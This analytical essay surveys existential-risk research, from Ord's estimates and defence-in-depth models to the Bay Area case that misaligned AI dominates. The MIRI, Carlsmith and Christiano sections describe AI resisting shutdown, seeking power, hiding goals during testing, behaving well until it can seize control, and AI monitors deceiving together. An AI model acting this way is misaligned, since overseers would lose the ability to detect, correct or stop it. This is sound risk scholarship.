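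In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird wrote that Ord's margin of error seemed surprisingly narrow for such a subject. Aird's database of estimates supports this view. James Fodor, responding directly to Ord, put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure, and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. He warned that his own figures should not be taken very seriously. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, put the total risk for the twenty-first century at about 1%. Aird added that the estimates in his database were probably not very independent, because many of the estimators had read or talked to one another. Agreement among the estimates is therefore weak evidence that they are correct.

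The top entry in a ranking of uncertain estimates is likely to be an overestimate, a problem decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten hazards each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and a researcher is equally likely to estimate each one ten times too high or ten times too low. The chance that at least one is estimated at 1 in 100 is more than 99.9%, and an estimate that high will head the list. The effect is strongest for hazards with the least evidence. This is a reason to trust the top of such a list less than the bottom, but it does not show that Ord's figure for AI is too high.

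*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, and its title states the conclusion. Bostrom's answer to this kind of doubt was that a probability isn't small just because it is hard to measure, and that doubt can even raise an estimate. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious error, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the overall risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the analysis's estimate. The argument is sound, but it can be used to raise the estimate for almost any speculative danger, including ones that nobody should spend money on.

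In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed his estimates and judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because the highest emissions path had become implausible and scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals due to expire and funding for arms-control work collapsing. For pandemics and AI, he found changes in both directions. He gave no new numbers because he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed enough to alter them.

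### Why AI comes first

AI has not always headed the list. In 2002 Bostrom roughly ranked the ways humanity might die out in a sudden disaster, and he put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Few researchers would put nanotechnology first today, which shows how much such rankings depend on what seems imminent at the time.

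In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI system far more capable than people could pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and that people might have no second chance to correct it. The details of that argument belong to the Bay Area approach, but it carries particular weight at Oxford because of the test that Bostrom and Ord apply. To end humanity's future, a disaster must reach people on remote islands and in submarines, or prevent the survivors from ever recovering. Unlike volcanic ash or a virus, an intelligent adversary could search for survivors.

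According to Risk Frontiers' *Ranking of potential causes of human extinction*, Ord put the typical expert's estimate of the chance that AI surpasses human intelligence this century at about 50%, and the chance that we then keep control of our destiny at about 80%. Multiplying 50% by the remaining 20% gives 10%. Half the range of plausible disagreement concerns the chance of keeping control, for which there is no historical record. Aird found it unclear whether Ord's "unaligned AI" covers only systems that seize power, or also misuse by people and a gradual loss of human control.

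One of Ord's reasons for hope in 2024 was that language models, unlike earlier game-playing systems, were not inherently agents. He expected that people could turn them into agents, and companies have since done so, which weakens that reason.

### Risk factors

Up to this point the label "hazard-centred" suits Ord, but *The Precipice* also has a place for the kind of danger that interests the Cambridge researchers. A *risk factor* is something that raises existential risk without itself being the final cause. Ord measured its contribution by comparing the total risk now with the total risk if the factor were as low as it could be:

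Contribution of F = Pr(X | F at its present level) − Pr(X | F at its lowest level)

Here X is an existential catastrophe, and Pr(X | …) is its probability under the stated condition. Ord's main example was war between great powers. He guessed that about a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if everyone knew that no such war would happen. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is about 1.7 percentage points, well above his figures for nuclear war and climate change as direct causes. He also guessed in an interview that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage points as a risk factor, compared with 0.1 as a direct cause.

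The top of that range matches the figure Halstead criticized, and his objection to arguments from cascades also applies here. Ord's formula defines the quantity clearly but does not help anyone measure it.

Contributions also cannot be added up. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that requires both great-power hostility and easy access to dangerous pathogens. Removing either would prevent it, so each contributes one percentage point, and their contributions sum to two points even though the risk is only one. The formula is better for estimating what one change would achieve than for dividing the risk among its causes.

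### A vulnerable world

Bostrom also wrote about vulnerability in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he suggested that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is much closer to the usual threshold for a global catastrophe than to extinction.

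The vulnerability comes from what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no dependable means of solving global problems of coordination. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Against that background he described four kinds of vulnerability:

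- With "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a handful of malicious people could devastate the world.
- With a "safe first strike", powerful states gain the means to cause such harm and have an incentive to use them.
- With "worse global warming", a great many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the total is ruinous.
- With "surprising strangelets", a technology carries a danger that nobody has noticed, like a physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter.

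The third of these resembles the monocultures Liu and colleagues describe, where sensible individual choices add up to a weakness. Liu and colleagues looked for weaknesses already present in society that a small shock could expose, whereas Bostrom looked for inventions that would turn an existing weakness into a disaster.

Bostrom considered much stronger policing and global governance as remedies, including surveillance that most people would find alarming. But in his 2012 classification he had warned that ubiquitous surveillance might make a regime impossible to overthrow, and that a stable global regime might block further technological change, which would count as permanent stagnation.

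### Origin, scaling and endgame

The Oxford work closest to the Cambridge grid is *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg. They wanted to identify the points at which people could stop an extinction, so they did not follow Avin and colleagues in sorting dangers by the life-support systems they undermine. They considered the two classifications complementary. Aird listed both in *Collection of ways of classifying existential risk pathways/mechanisms* and judged the Oxford one probably more useful.

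Each danger receives three labels. Its *origin* explains why people failed to prevent it. An asteroid is a natural risk because nobody sets it off. If a small group causes the danger, the risk is *unseen* if the group did not foresee the harm, an *accident* if it foresaw the harm but did not intend it, and *malicious* if it intended the harm. For large numbers of people, the matching labels are *latent* (asbestos before anyone knew it caused disease), *commons* (countries knowingly continuing to burn fossil fuels) and *conflict*. Arnscheidt and colleagues use "latent risk" differently, for a danger that stays dormant until conditions change.

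*Scaling* describes how the harm becomes global. A *large* risk is global from the start, a *leverage* risk grows in a few big steps, and a *cascading* risk grows in many small ones, like an epidemic. Cascading risks usually leave the most time to respond.

The *endgame* is how the disaster reaches everyone. The disaster may be everywhere at once (*ubiquity*), people may carry it with them (*vector*), or someone or something may deliberately hunt down the survivors (*agency*). It may also kill indirectly, by ruining the environment (*habitat*) or removing an ability people need for long-term survival (*capability*).

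| Example | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A proxy war escalates to nuclear war and irreversible collapse | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
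| Unforeseen rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills people to stop them interfering | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

This classification separates the two nuclear wars, which a list of hazards would put under one heading, because they differ in origin and endgame. Their remedies also differ. More reliable warning systems would help against a false alarm, diplomacy against an escalating war, and food reserves against a nuclear winter. "Unseen" is an awkward label for the AI scenario, which Bostrom had described at book length six years earlier. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues chose it because they knew of no existing machine-learning method that could behave this way.

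### Three layers of defence

The three labels correspond to three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given danger as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience. If each layer fails one time in ten, p is 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of the three halves the total, to 1 in 2,000.

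Improvements to different layers should therefore be compared by the proportion by which they cut each layer's failure rate. Cutting a failure rate from 90% to 80% reduces the total by about a ninth, while cutting it from 20% to 10% halves the total, although both are changes of ten percentage points. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because the damage is global almost at once, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflection and food supplies. When every layer has a reasonable chance of working, a large enough budget should be split among them all, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out.

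The three-factor model is the strongest practical reply to the claim that Oxford researchers care only about triggers, because two of its factors concern what happens after the hazard has struck. Some terrible dangers rank low under the model because a disaster that is likely to start and spread still poses little risk of extinction if survivors almost always recover.

### When the layers fail together

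The figure of 1 in 1,000 holds only if g and e are conditional on the earlier layers having failed, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define them. Multiplying separate averages for each layer would repeat the mistake Cox found in the American terrorism formula.

Suppose the world is in a bad state, such as a great-power war, a tenth of the time. In that state each layer fails half the time. In the other nine-tenths each layer fails only 1 time in 18. Averaged over both, every layer still fails exactly one time in ten. But the chance that all three fail is now

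0.1 × (1/2)³ + 0.9 × (1/18)³ ≈ 0.0127

or about 1 in 79, nearly 13 times the original estimate. The formula still holds with the correct inputs. Once prevention has failed, the world is probably in its bad state, so response fails about 28% of the time and resilience, after both have failed, about 46%. Multiplying 10%, 28% and 46% gives the true total. If the layers always failed together, it would be 1 in 10.

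The 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history, followed this pattern on a small scale. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted aircraft there, and the crowding prevented controllers from keeping taxiing planes off the runway. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the case to argue that one catastrophe can disable the defences against the next. They also cite the model of synchronous failure and suggest that specialisation and global interdependence may be weakening resilience, but they admit that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers.

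Those interactions change which measures are worth funding. In the invented example, the bad state contributes nearly 99% of the risk by Ord's formula, even though it occurs only a tenth of the time and directly kills nobody in the calculation. Making it half as common would almost halve the total risk. Halving the failure rate of the resilience layer in both states would halve the total, but halving it only in good times would cut the total by less than 1%. A food plan that relied on open trade might work only in good times.

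The result would be milder if failures of the defences were less correlated, and nobody has measured how correlated they are in practice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether additional money would do most good against particular hazards, whole classes of hazards, or the factors that weaken every layer of defence at once.

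## The Bay Area approach: misaligned AI as the decisive danger

The Oxford model of defence in depth assigns each layer of protection a probability of failing. That suits asteroids and volcanoes, which strike regardless of the state of the defences. An AI system capable of planning could wait until the defences were weak, or avoid the strong ones. Many researchers around San Francisco think such a system is the greatest danger humanity faces, and some think it would leave no chance to correct a mistake.

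### The strong form of the argument

The best-known statement of this view is Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. Soares qualified the title on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying he means superhuman AI built with "anything remotely like modern methods" and with today's limited understanding of how AI works.

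MIRI's essay *The Problem* sets out the reasoning step by step, beginning with the claim that AI will not stop at the human level. Board game programs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before overtaking them, and AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to surpassing every human player in three days.

MIRI next claims that a system able to finish long, complicated tasks must keep pursuing a target when its plans go wrong. It calls this goal-oriented behaviour and doesn't think it requires humanlike desires. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does and switches to another plan if one is blocked.

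MIRI also argues that developers cannot reliably give such a system the goals they intend. They adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its inner workings by hand, and many different goals could produce the same score. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat that once guided them to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food.

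An unintended goal would be dangerous even if it sounded harmless. A system is less likely to achieve its goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one, and money, computers and influence help with most goals. Almost any long-term goal could therefore give a system a reason to resist its makers and gather power. Researchers call this tendency of different goals to favour the same means *instrumental convergence*.

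Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose the resulting conflict as easily as the best human players lose to chess programs. The online *Resources for Chapter 6* of their book, which accompanies the chapter "We'd Lose", describes trying to contain a superintelligent system as "a dicey affair". Adler's review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains their argument that developers could not learn from failure, because engineers can test their ideas only while a system is too weak to kill everyone, but those ideas must work the first time it is strong enough. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively in the near term.

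### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to show which parts of this argument people disagree about. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided it into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

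| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
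| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in a note that gave no new figures for the individual premises. He had already warned that his figures were unstable. His low and high guesses for the premises produced overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and he mostly discussed the subject with people who were already worried about it.

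Multiplying many steps can also bias the result downwards, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. To reach MIRI's 90% through six steps, each would need a probability of about 98%. MIRI estimates the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response, while Carlsmith estimates the chance of a permanent loss of control by 2070, whatever governments do. Even allowing for that difference, a gap this wide reflects a real disagreement about how often people would manage to correct a dangerous system.

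### Objections and replies

Success at Go is weak evidence that AI will succeed at science, because Go has fixed rules and a program can practise millions of games in days, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Carlsmith accepts that the need for experiments and computing power could slow an AI system's improvement. But his premise about feasibility only requires AI to beat the best people at some tasks that confer power, and he thought that giving this less than a 10% chance of happening by 2070 would be strangely confident.

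**Incentives.** Collections of specialised programs might do most of the valuable work without any of them making its own plans. Most of Carlsmith's 20% doubt came from this possibility. MIRI replies that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and points to OpenAI's o1 model, which planned and persisted more than earlier language models. Companies now sell AI agents, which supports the reply but doesn't settle whether the most useful agents will also need to understand how to gain power over people.

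**Difficulty of alignment.** People control how they train AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. People can also test a system before using it, and nobody will buy one that plainly disobeys. Carlsmith gives these objections enough weight to put the premise below 50%. But he replies that tests show what a system does and may not reveal its objectives. If trainers penalise lying, the system may learn only to avoid lies that they would detect. He imagines engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than humans, that design vaccines in return for food. In a pandemic there would be enormous pressure to use them, even if everyone knew they might seize power if they could.

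MIRI cites a 2024 experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model hid its instructions during evaluations. Because the researchers had planted those instructions, the experiment supports the claim that testing can miss a hidden goal, but not the claim that ordinary training creates one.

**Harmful power-seeking.** Power may be useful for a goal without being worth the trouble of seizing. For example, a program that has to finish this month's accounts gains very little from controlling the world. Carlsmith agrees that many systems may have goals too short-term or abilities too limited to do great damage, and he expects "warning shots", early failures that alert people to the problem. But he doubts that warnings would be enough. Training might hide a flaw without removing it, and better systems would be better at predicting which bad behavior people would notice. He also points out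 that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments have still not stopped climate change.

The risk also rises with the number of developers. If 100 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of releasing a dangerous system, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so.

**Permanent loss of control.** A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. Damage on that scale is still far from the defeat of humanity. To get that far, a hostile system would need computers, money, and factories or human helpers, and it might face other AI systems working for the defence. People have also restrained some technologies, including human cloning.

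Carlsmith replies that safe systems may be slower or more expensive, so the most careful developers could fall behind. A dangerous system might also behave well for years, until it could take power at little risk. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* goes further, predicting that a superintelligent adversary would make itself "indispensable or undetectable" before striking. That prediction is hard to test, because a safe system and a patient, dangerous one would both be expected to behave well. Good behaviour should therefore give little comfort to anyone who accepts the prediction, though it isn't evidence of danger either.

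**Catastrophe.** Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that AI systems that displaced humanity would build a good future because their intelligence had led them to the right values. A program built to lose at chess would get better at losing as it became more intelligent, and would not discover that it ought to win. He thinks sharing power with AI might turn out to be right, provided people chose it deliberately, and he doesn't claim that humans have a right to rule AI forever.

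### Why this view gives resilience little weight

Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to avoid the clean-up crew. Pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison because selection or design has made them good at copying themselves, but they cannot study a containment plan and work out a way round it. An intelligent adversary can, so repairing one weakness may simply lead it to exploit another, much as Stockfish switches to a new plan when one is blocked.

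An example with invented figures shows how much less a repair can help against an adversary than against a random hazard. Suppose a society can be brought down in three ways, which succeed 50%, 45% and 40% of the time when attempted. A hazard that hits one of the three at random succeeds 45% of the time on average. If the government completely repairs the first weakness, that falls to about 28%, a reduction of more than a third. An adversary that knows the odds uses the first route and succeeds 50% of the time. After the repair it uses the second and succeeds 45% of the time, so the same repair reduces the risk by only a tenth.

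The result depends on the adversary having good alternatives. If the other two routes succeeded only 5% of the time, the repair would cut its chance of success from 50% to 5%. Resilience would therefore be valuable against an AI system with one or two promising ways to gain power. Carlsmith's list of what such a system might need, from secrecy to factories, suggests that defenders could make several routes harder at once. They could also force the system to use slower or more conspicuous methods. The case for neglecting resilience is strongest against the system Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which is so much more capable than its opponents that it would nearly always find another way.

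Liu and colleagues allowed for hazards so large that vulnerability would hardly matter, and a superintelligent adversary would be one. Someone who expects to face such an adversary has good reason to spend on preventing it. MIRI argues that survival probably depends on delaying superintelligence for as long as necessary. Grain stocks and backup power stations would not help delay it.

### Disagreement within the Bay Area

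MIRI has become more pessimistic. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, that announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. Others in the same circles share the worry but not the near-certainty. In his Astral Codex Ten review of the 2025 book, Scott Alexander contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who prefer moderate language and cooperation with companies and governments.

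Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences, is far less pessimistic than MIRI. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that a failure to align AI would make humanity's future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He also pictures the failure differently. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people could lose control after AI has spread through the economy, and rejects the usual image of a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise.

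In the slow version, which he calls "going out with a whimper", AI becomes very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure. A police force, for example, can use it to reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints rather than preventing crime. Companies increase their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. At first people notice and choose better measures, but eventually the systems become too complicated for anyone to correct without more AI, which also pursues simple measures. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

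In the sudden version, training has produced some systems that seek influence and do useful work as long as that is the best way to gain more influence. Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some automated systems would fail in response to the shock, their failure would enlarge it, and others would then fail too. This mechanism is much the same as the amplification that Arnscheidt and colleagues described six years later. After an ordinary collapse people can start to rebuild, but after this one they would still face capable systems competing with them for control.

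Resilience matters more in this scenario than in MIRI's, because failures would have fewer chances to spread in a society with fewer crises and less dependence on automation. Christiano warned that reducing that dependence could be very expensive. He also noted that if people deal promptly with every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act on the larger danger.

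Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, focused on why many AI systems might fail together. He imagined a world in which AI writes most code, runs factories and investment firms, and would fight any war. Humans could no longer follow the details, so AI systems would have to police other AI systems. Developers would probably have trained both groups in similar ways, so if that training taught some systems to deceive people, it might have taught the others too. In the Oxford model's terms, the layers of defence would then have a common cause of failure.

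Unlike MIRI, Christiano expected that if these problems were real, researchers would probably get clear experimental evidence of them in advance. If he is right, people could learn from mistakes before the stakes became extreme, and the argument that alignment must work the first time would be much weaker.

### Sorting AI risks by who is accountable

The Bay Area work closest to the Cambridge approach is *TASRA*, by Critch and Russell (2023) of the University of California, Berkeley. They objected that most research on societal and existential risks from AI had focused on the misalignment of a single advanced system. They sorted the risks by who built the technology, what the builders expected and whether they meant to do harm.

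| Type | Who is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group | Many firms' trading programs interact and crash a market |
| Bigger than expected | Creators who expected no major effect | A free advice bot spreads to half of all young adults, and many leave their jobs |
| Worse than expected | Creators who expected a large but safe effect | An email assistant teaches its users to distrust one another |
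| Wilful indifference | Creators who knowingly allow harm as a side effect | A company's software causes problems that only its own products can solve |
| Criminal weaponisation | Non-state groups that intend harm | Terrorists use AI in an attack |
| State weaponisation | States that intend harm | A government uses AI in a war |

Critch and Russell's scheme has no separate category for the AI takeover that worries MIRI. They discuss the alignment of a single system mainly under "worse than expected", which also includes their example of an email assistant. Like Liu and colleagues' division of vulnerabilities into omission, negligence and intention, the scheme does not show which risks are largest.

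Their main contribution to the argument is a story about the first type. Software takes over the work of managers, then of nearly everyone, and companies that insist on human staff go out of business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until those in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing can keep going without human input. Living standards rise for years, but these companies have no commercial reason to protect people, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people understand what is happening, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot easily shut them down.

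Competition drives most of the danger in this story, as it does in the Cambridge account of vulnerability, and no rogue system has to escape from a laboratory. Critch and Russell therefore recommend supervising the whole "algorithmic economy", with regular checks on whether people could still shut it down or redirect it, as well as testing individual products as regulators test food and drugs. Their real example of diffuse responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms wiped over $1 trillion off American share prices in minutes. People were able to step in and reverse the damage because the markets did not yet run without them.

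## AI as an amplifier of existing weaknesses

An AI system could help cause a catastrophe without pursuing any goal of its own. It might give a terrorist a skill they lacked, fail in thousands of hospitals at once, or make a government less dependent on the people it governs. The damage would depend heavily on the strength of the surrounding institutions, so these dangers are a natural subject for researchers who classify catastrophes by vulnerability. But those researchers have not settled where AI belongs, even in the papers that shaped the Cambridge approach.

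### AI in the Cambridge papers

Avin and colleagues included AI in their grid only as a weapon. They mentioned accidents with advanced AI in the text, but called both these and weaponisation "more speculative" than nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. The misaligned system that worries MIRI therefore has no entry of its own.

Liu and colleagues discussed AI at greater length. They accepted that a superintelligent system would be enough to cause an existential outcome, but argued that "narrow" AI, which performs specific tasks, could make other catastrophes more likely. Their main example is surveillance software that combines automated hacking, sensor data and drones. It could help the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also give a totalitarian government accurate information about whom to repress. And if it revealed missiles or submarines that a nuclear state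 had thought were hidden, that state might fear losing them in a surprise attack and feel pressure to fire early.

They also described a slower effect, in which unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda might make the public so anxious or distrustful that governments pass hasty regulations or stop cooperating with one another. Countries would then be less able to deal with climate change or synthetic biology, as well as AI. This is possible, but fear can also encourage cooperation. The Cuban missile crisis frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into setting up a hotline within a year.

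The tables in the same paper show that AI fits awkwardly in a list of vulnerabilities. Misaligned AI appears among the intentional weaknesses, next to launch-on-warning, although nobody intends misalignment. AI fits better where it appears again, under indirect exposure, as a side effect of arrangements made for other purposes.

Arnscheidt and colleagues count advanced AI as a hazard and think society could amplify the effects of weaker AI too. They add that using more AI in farming would deepen people's dependence on technology. In their account, society mainly amplifies the harm from AI, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly describe AI amplifying other dangers. Stronger institutions would help in either case, but restricting AI would do little about a weakness that another shock could also expose.

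### How much could a risk factor add?

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) is the most direct statement of the view that AI worsens other dangers. They argued that the social and political harms of AI already in use may "magnify, complicate, or exacerbate" other existential risks, in addition to the damage they do now. AI would be an intermediate step towards a catastrophe, and something else could be the final cause. They presented the paper as a first step and invited other researchers to estimate how likely each route is. Without such estimates, Halstead's objection to arguments from cascades applies here too.

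Ord put the existential risk from unaligned AI this century at 1 in 10, and his estimates for all other dangers add up to about 9%. By these rough figures, AI would have to double every one of those other risks to add about as much risk as misalignment. If it raised only the existential risk from nuclear war, by half, it would add a risk of 1 in 2,000.

The comparison changes when global catastrophes count as well as existential ones. A nuclear war is far more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to end its future, so AI that made such a war slightly more likely could add a good deal to global catastrophic risk but little to existential risk. Much of the disagreement about whether present-day AI matters for catastrophic risk depends on which of these two risks a researcher is counting.

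*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of CSER, argues that regulators need to deal with both the present harms of AI and its existential risk, and that a joined-up approach would avoid inefficient specialisation. It responds to a *Nature* editorial and other commentaries that dismissed existential risk, usually on the grounds that present harms deserve the attention instead. This is a good reason for the two groups of researchers to cooperate, even if present harms never lead to a catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make the stronger claim that present harms might lead to one.

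### AI as a tool for attackers

Testing that claim requires following each route from beginning to end. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does this for six dangers, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. A step-by-step account helps to identify where people could intervene and can show which step has the least support. Writers on AI often conflate three routes with different weak points, in which AI serves as a tool for attackers, becomes a shared point of failure, or erodes human control.

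AI can turn an attacker into a global threat only if it supplies a skill the attacker lacked, the attacker uses that skill to make a working weapon without being caught, and the weapon does harm worldwide despite the defences against it. For most weapons, causing harm on a global scale is the hardest of these conditions to meet.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) considered whether swarms of armed drones could cause a global catastrophe. They set a low threshold of a million deaths across several regions within a few years, and still concluded that drones would probably not reach it in the near future. Matthijs Maas had also co-written the paper on boring apocalypses.

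Anthony Aguirre estimated that a small lethal drone might cost as little as $100. If half the drones succeeded and delivery doubled the cost, an attack with 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones and $40 million, which is within the estimated price range of a single North Korean nuclear warhead. On the same assumptions, a million deaths would take two million drones, and killing a tenth of humanity would take 1.6 billion, more than 160 years of consumer drone sales at the rate forecast for 2030.

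Maas and colleagues relied partly on a 2019 estimate that buyers worldwide would purchase only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. That estimate now looks too low. Ukraine alone has since reported building more than a million drones in a year, although human pilots steer most of them. Maas and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that governments can expand production quickly when they expect a war against an equally strong opponent. Supply is therefore a weaker obstacle to a million deaths than it seemed in 2023, but it remains a very large one to the death of a tenth of humanity. States that want to kill on that scale also have nuclear weapons already.

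A pathogen would avoid the problem of scale because it replicates. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, worries that AI will let small laboratories with little expertise make deadlier pathogens. As a warning, she cites research by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on whether drug-discovery software could help design toxic compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. However, VX does not replicate, and a design still has to be made into a weapon. For a pathogen, the main obstacle is probably the laboratory work, which advice from a computer can guide but not carry out.

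How much AI amplifies existing weaknesses also depends on how much it helps defenders. The surveillance that Liu and colleagues describe might catch an attacker before the release. In cyberattacks, Maas and colleagues think AI clearly helps attackers but are less sure that it helps defenders as much.

### Nuclear weapons: the destructive power already exists

Maas and colleagues consider AI much more dangerous in combination with nuclear weapons. An American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone, so AI could raise the risk of catastrophe just by making nuclear war more likely, without making the weapons more destructive.

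The most obvious way for AI to increase nuclear risk would be for governments to let software decide when to launch. The Soviet Union came close to this with a system called Perimeter, which a small crew operated. It could launch the arsenal semi-automatically during a crisis if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. But few governments now seem interested in automating the decision, and senior American defence officials have said that a human will always take part. There are also technical obstacles, including a shortage of reliable images of targets, such as mobile missile launchers, to train a system on.

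AI outside the chain of command could still contribute to a war. If it speeds up conventional fighting, leaders have less time to check a warning. A fabricated report might convince them that an attack is under way, and a third country could plant one to provoke a war between its rivals. A cyberattack on communications that serve both conventional and nuclear forces could look like preparation for a first strike. Even AI that doesn't work might contribute, because a government that overestimates its rival's systems may act rashly out of fear.

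All these scenarios are hypothetical, and their least certain step is the one from a false or hurried signal to a decision to launch. During the Cold War, officers and leaders received several false warnings and did not fire. Better software might also have identified some of those warnings as false. Maas and colleagues caution that automatic safeguards can backfire by making a system more complicated and its operators too trusting of it. Both the benefit and the harm are plausible, and nobody knows which would be larger.

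### AI as a shared point of failure

An accident could also do great damage if many organisations relied on the same AI system, or on a few systems trained in similar ways. A flaw would then affect them all at once. If their staff could not take over in time, the failure might spread to other organisations that depended on them. An attacker could also exploit the flaw.

Liu and colleagues gave an example from ordinary computing, the Spectre and Meltdown security flaws, which were made public in 2018 and affected processor chips in an enormous number of computers. AI adds ways for an error to spread. Kasirzadeh points out that one system may treat another's mistaken output as fact and pass it on. Corrupted data can also reach many models through a shared training process.

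This route would require a failure to last long enough for people to run out of something essential. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in many countries. Most of the affected organisations were working again within days. Engineers identified the fault quickly. So many machines failed because they ran the same software, but this also meant that the same repair worked on all of them.

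A failure would be harder to repair if it cut off the electricity or communications that engineers needed, or if organisations had dismissed the people who knew how to work without the software. A hospital can go back to paper for a week only if its nurses still know the procedure. Governments can check for these weaknesses in advance, and the familiar precautions are to use more than one supplier and to practise working by hand regularly. But these precautions cost money every year, so companies are tempted to skip them, just as they are tempted to keep small stocks.

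### AI as a solvent of human control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that AI might also weaken people's control over institutions even if every AI system worked as its owner wished. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers cannot ignore all of them for long, and a company has to pay its workers enough to keep them.

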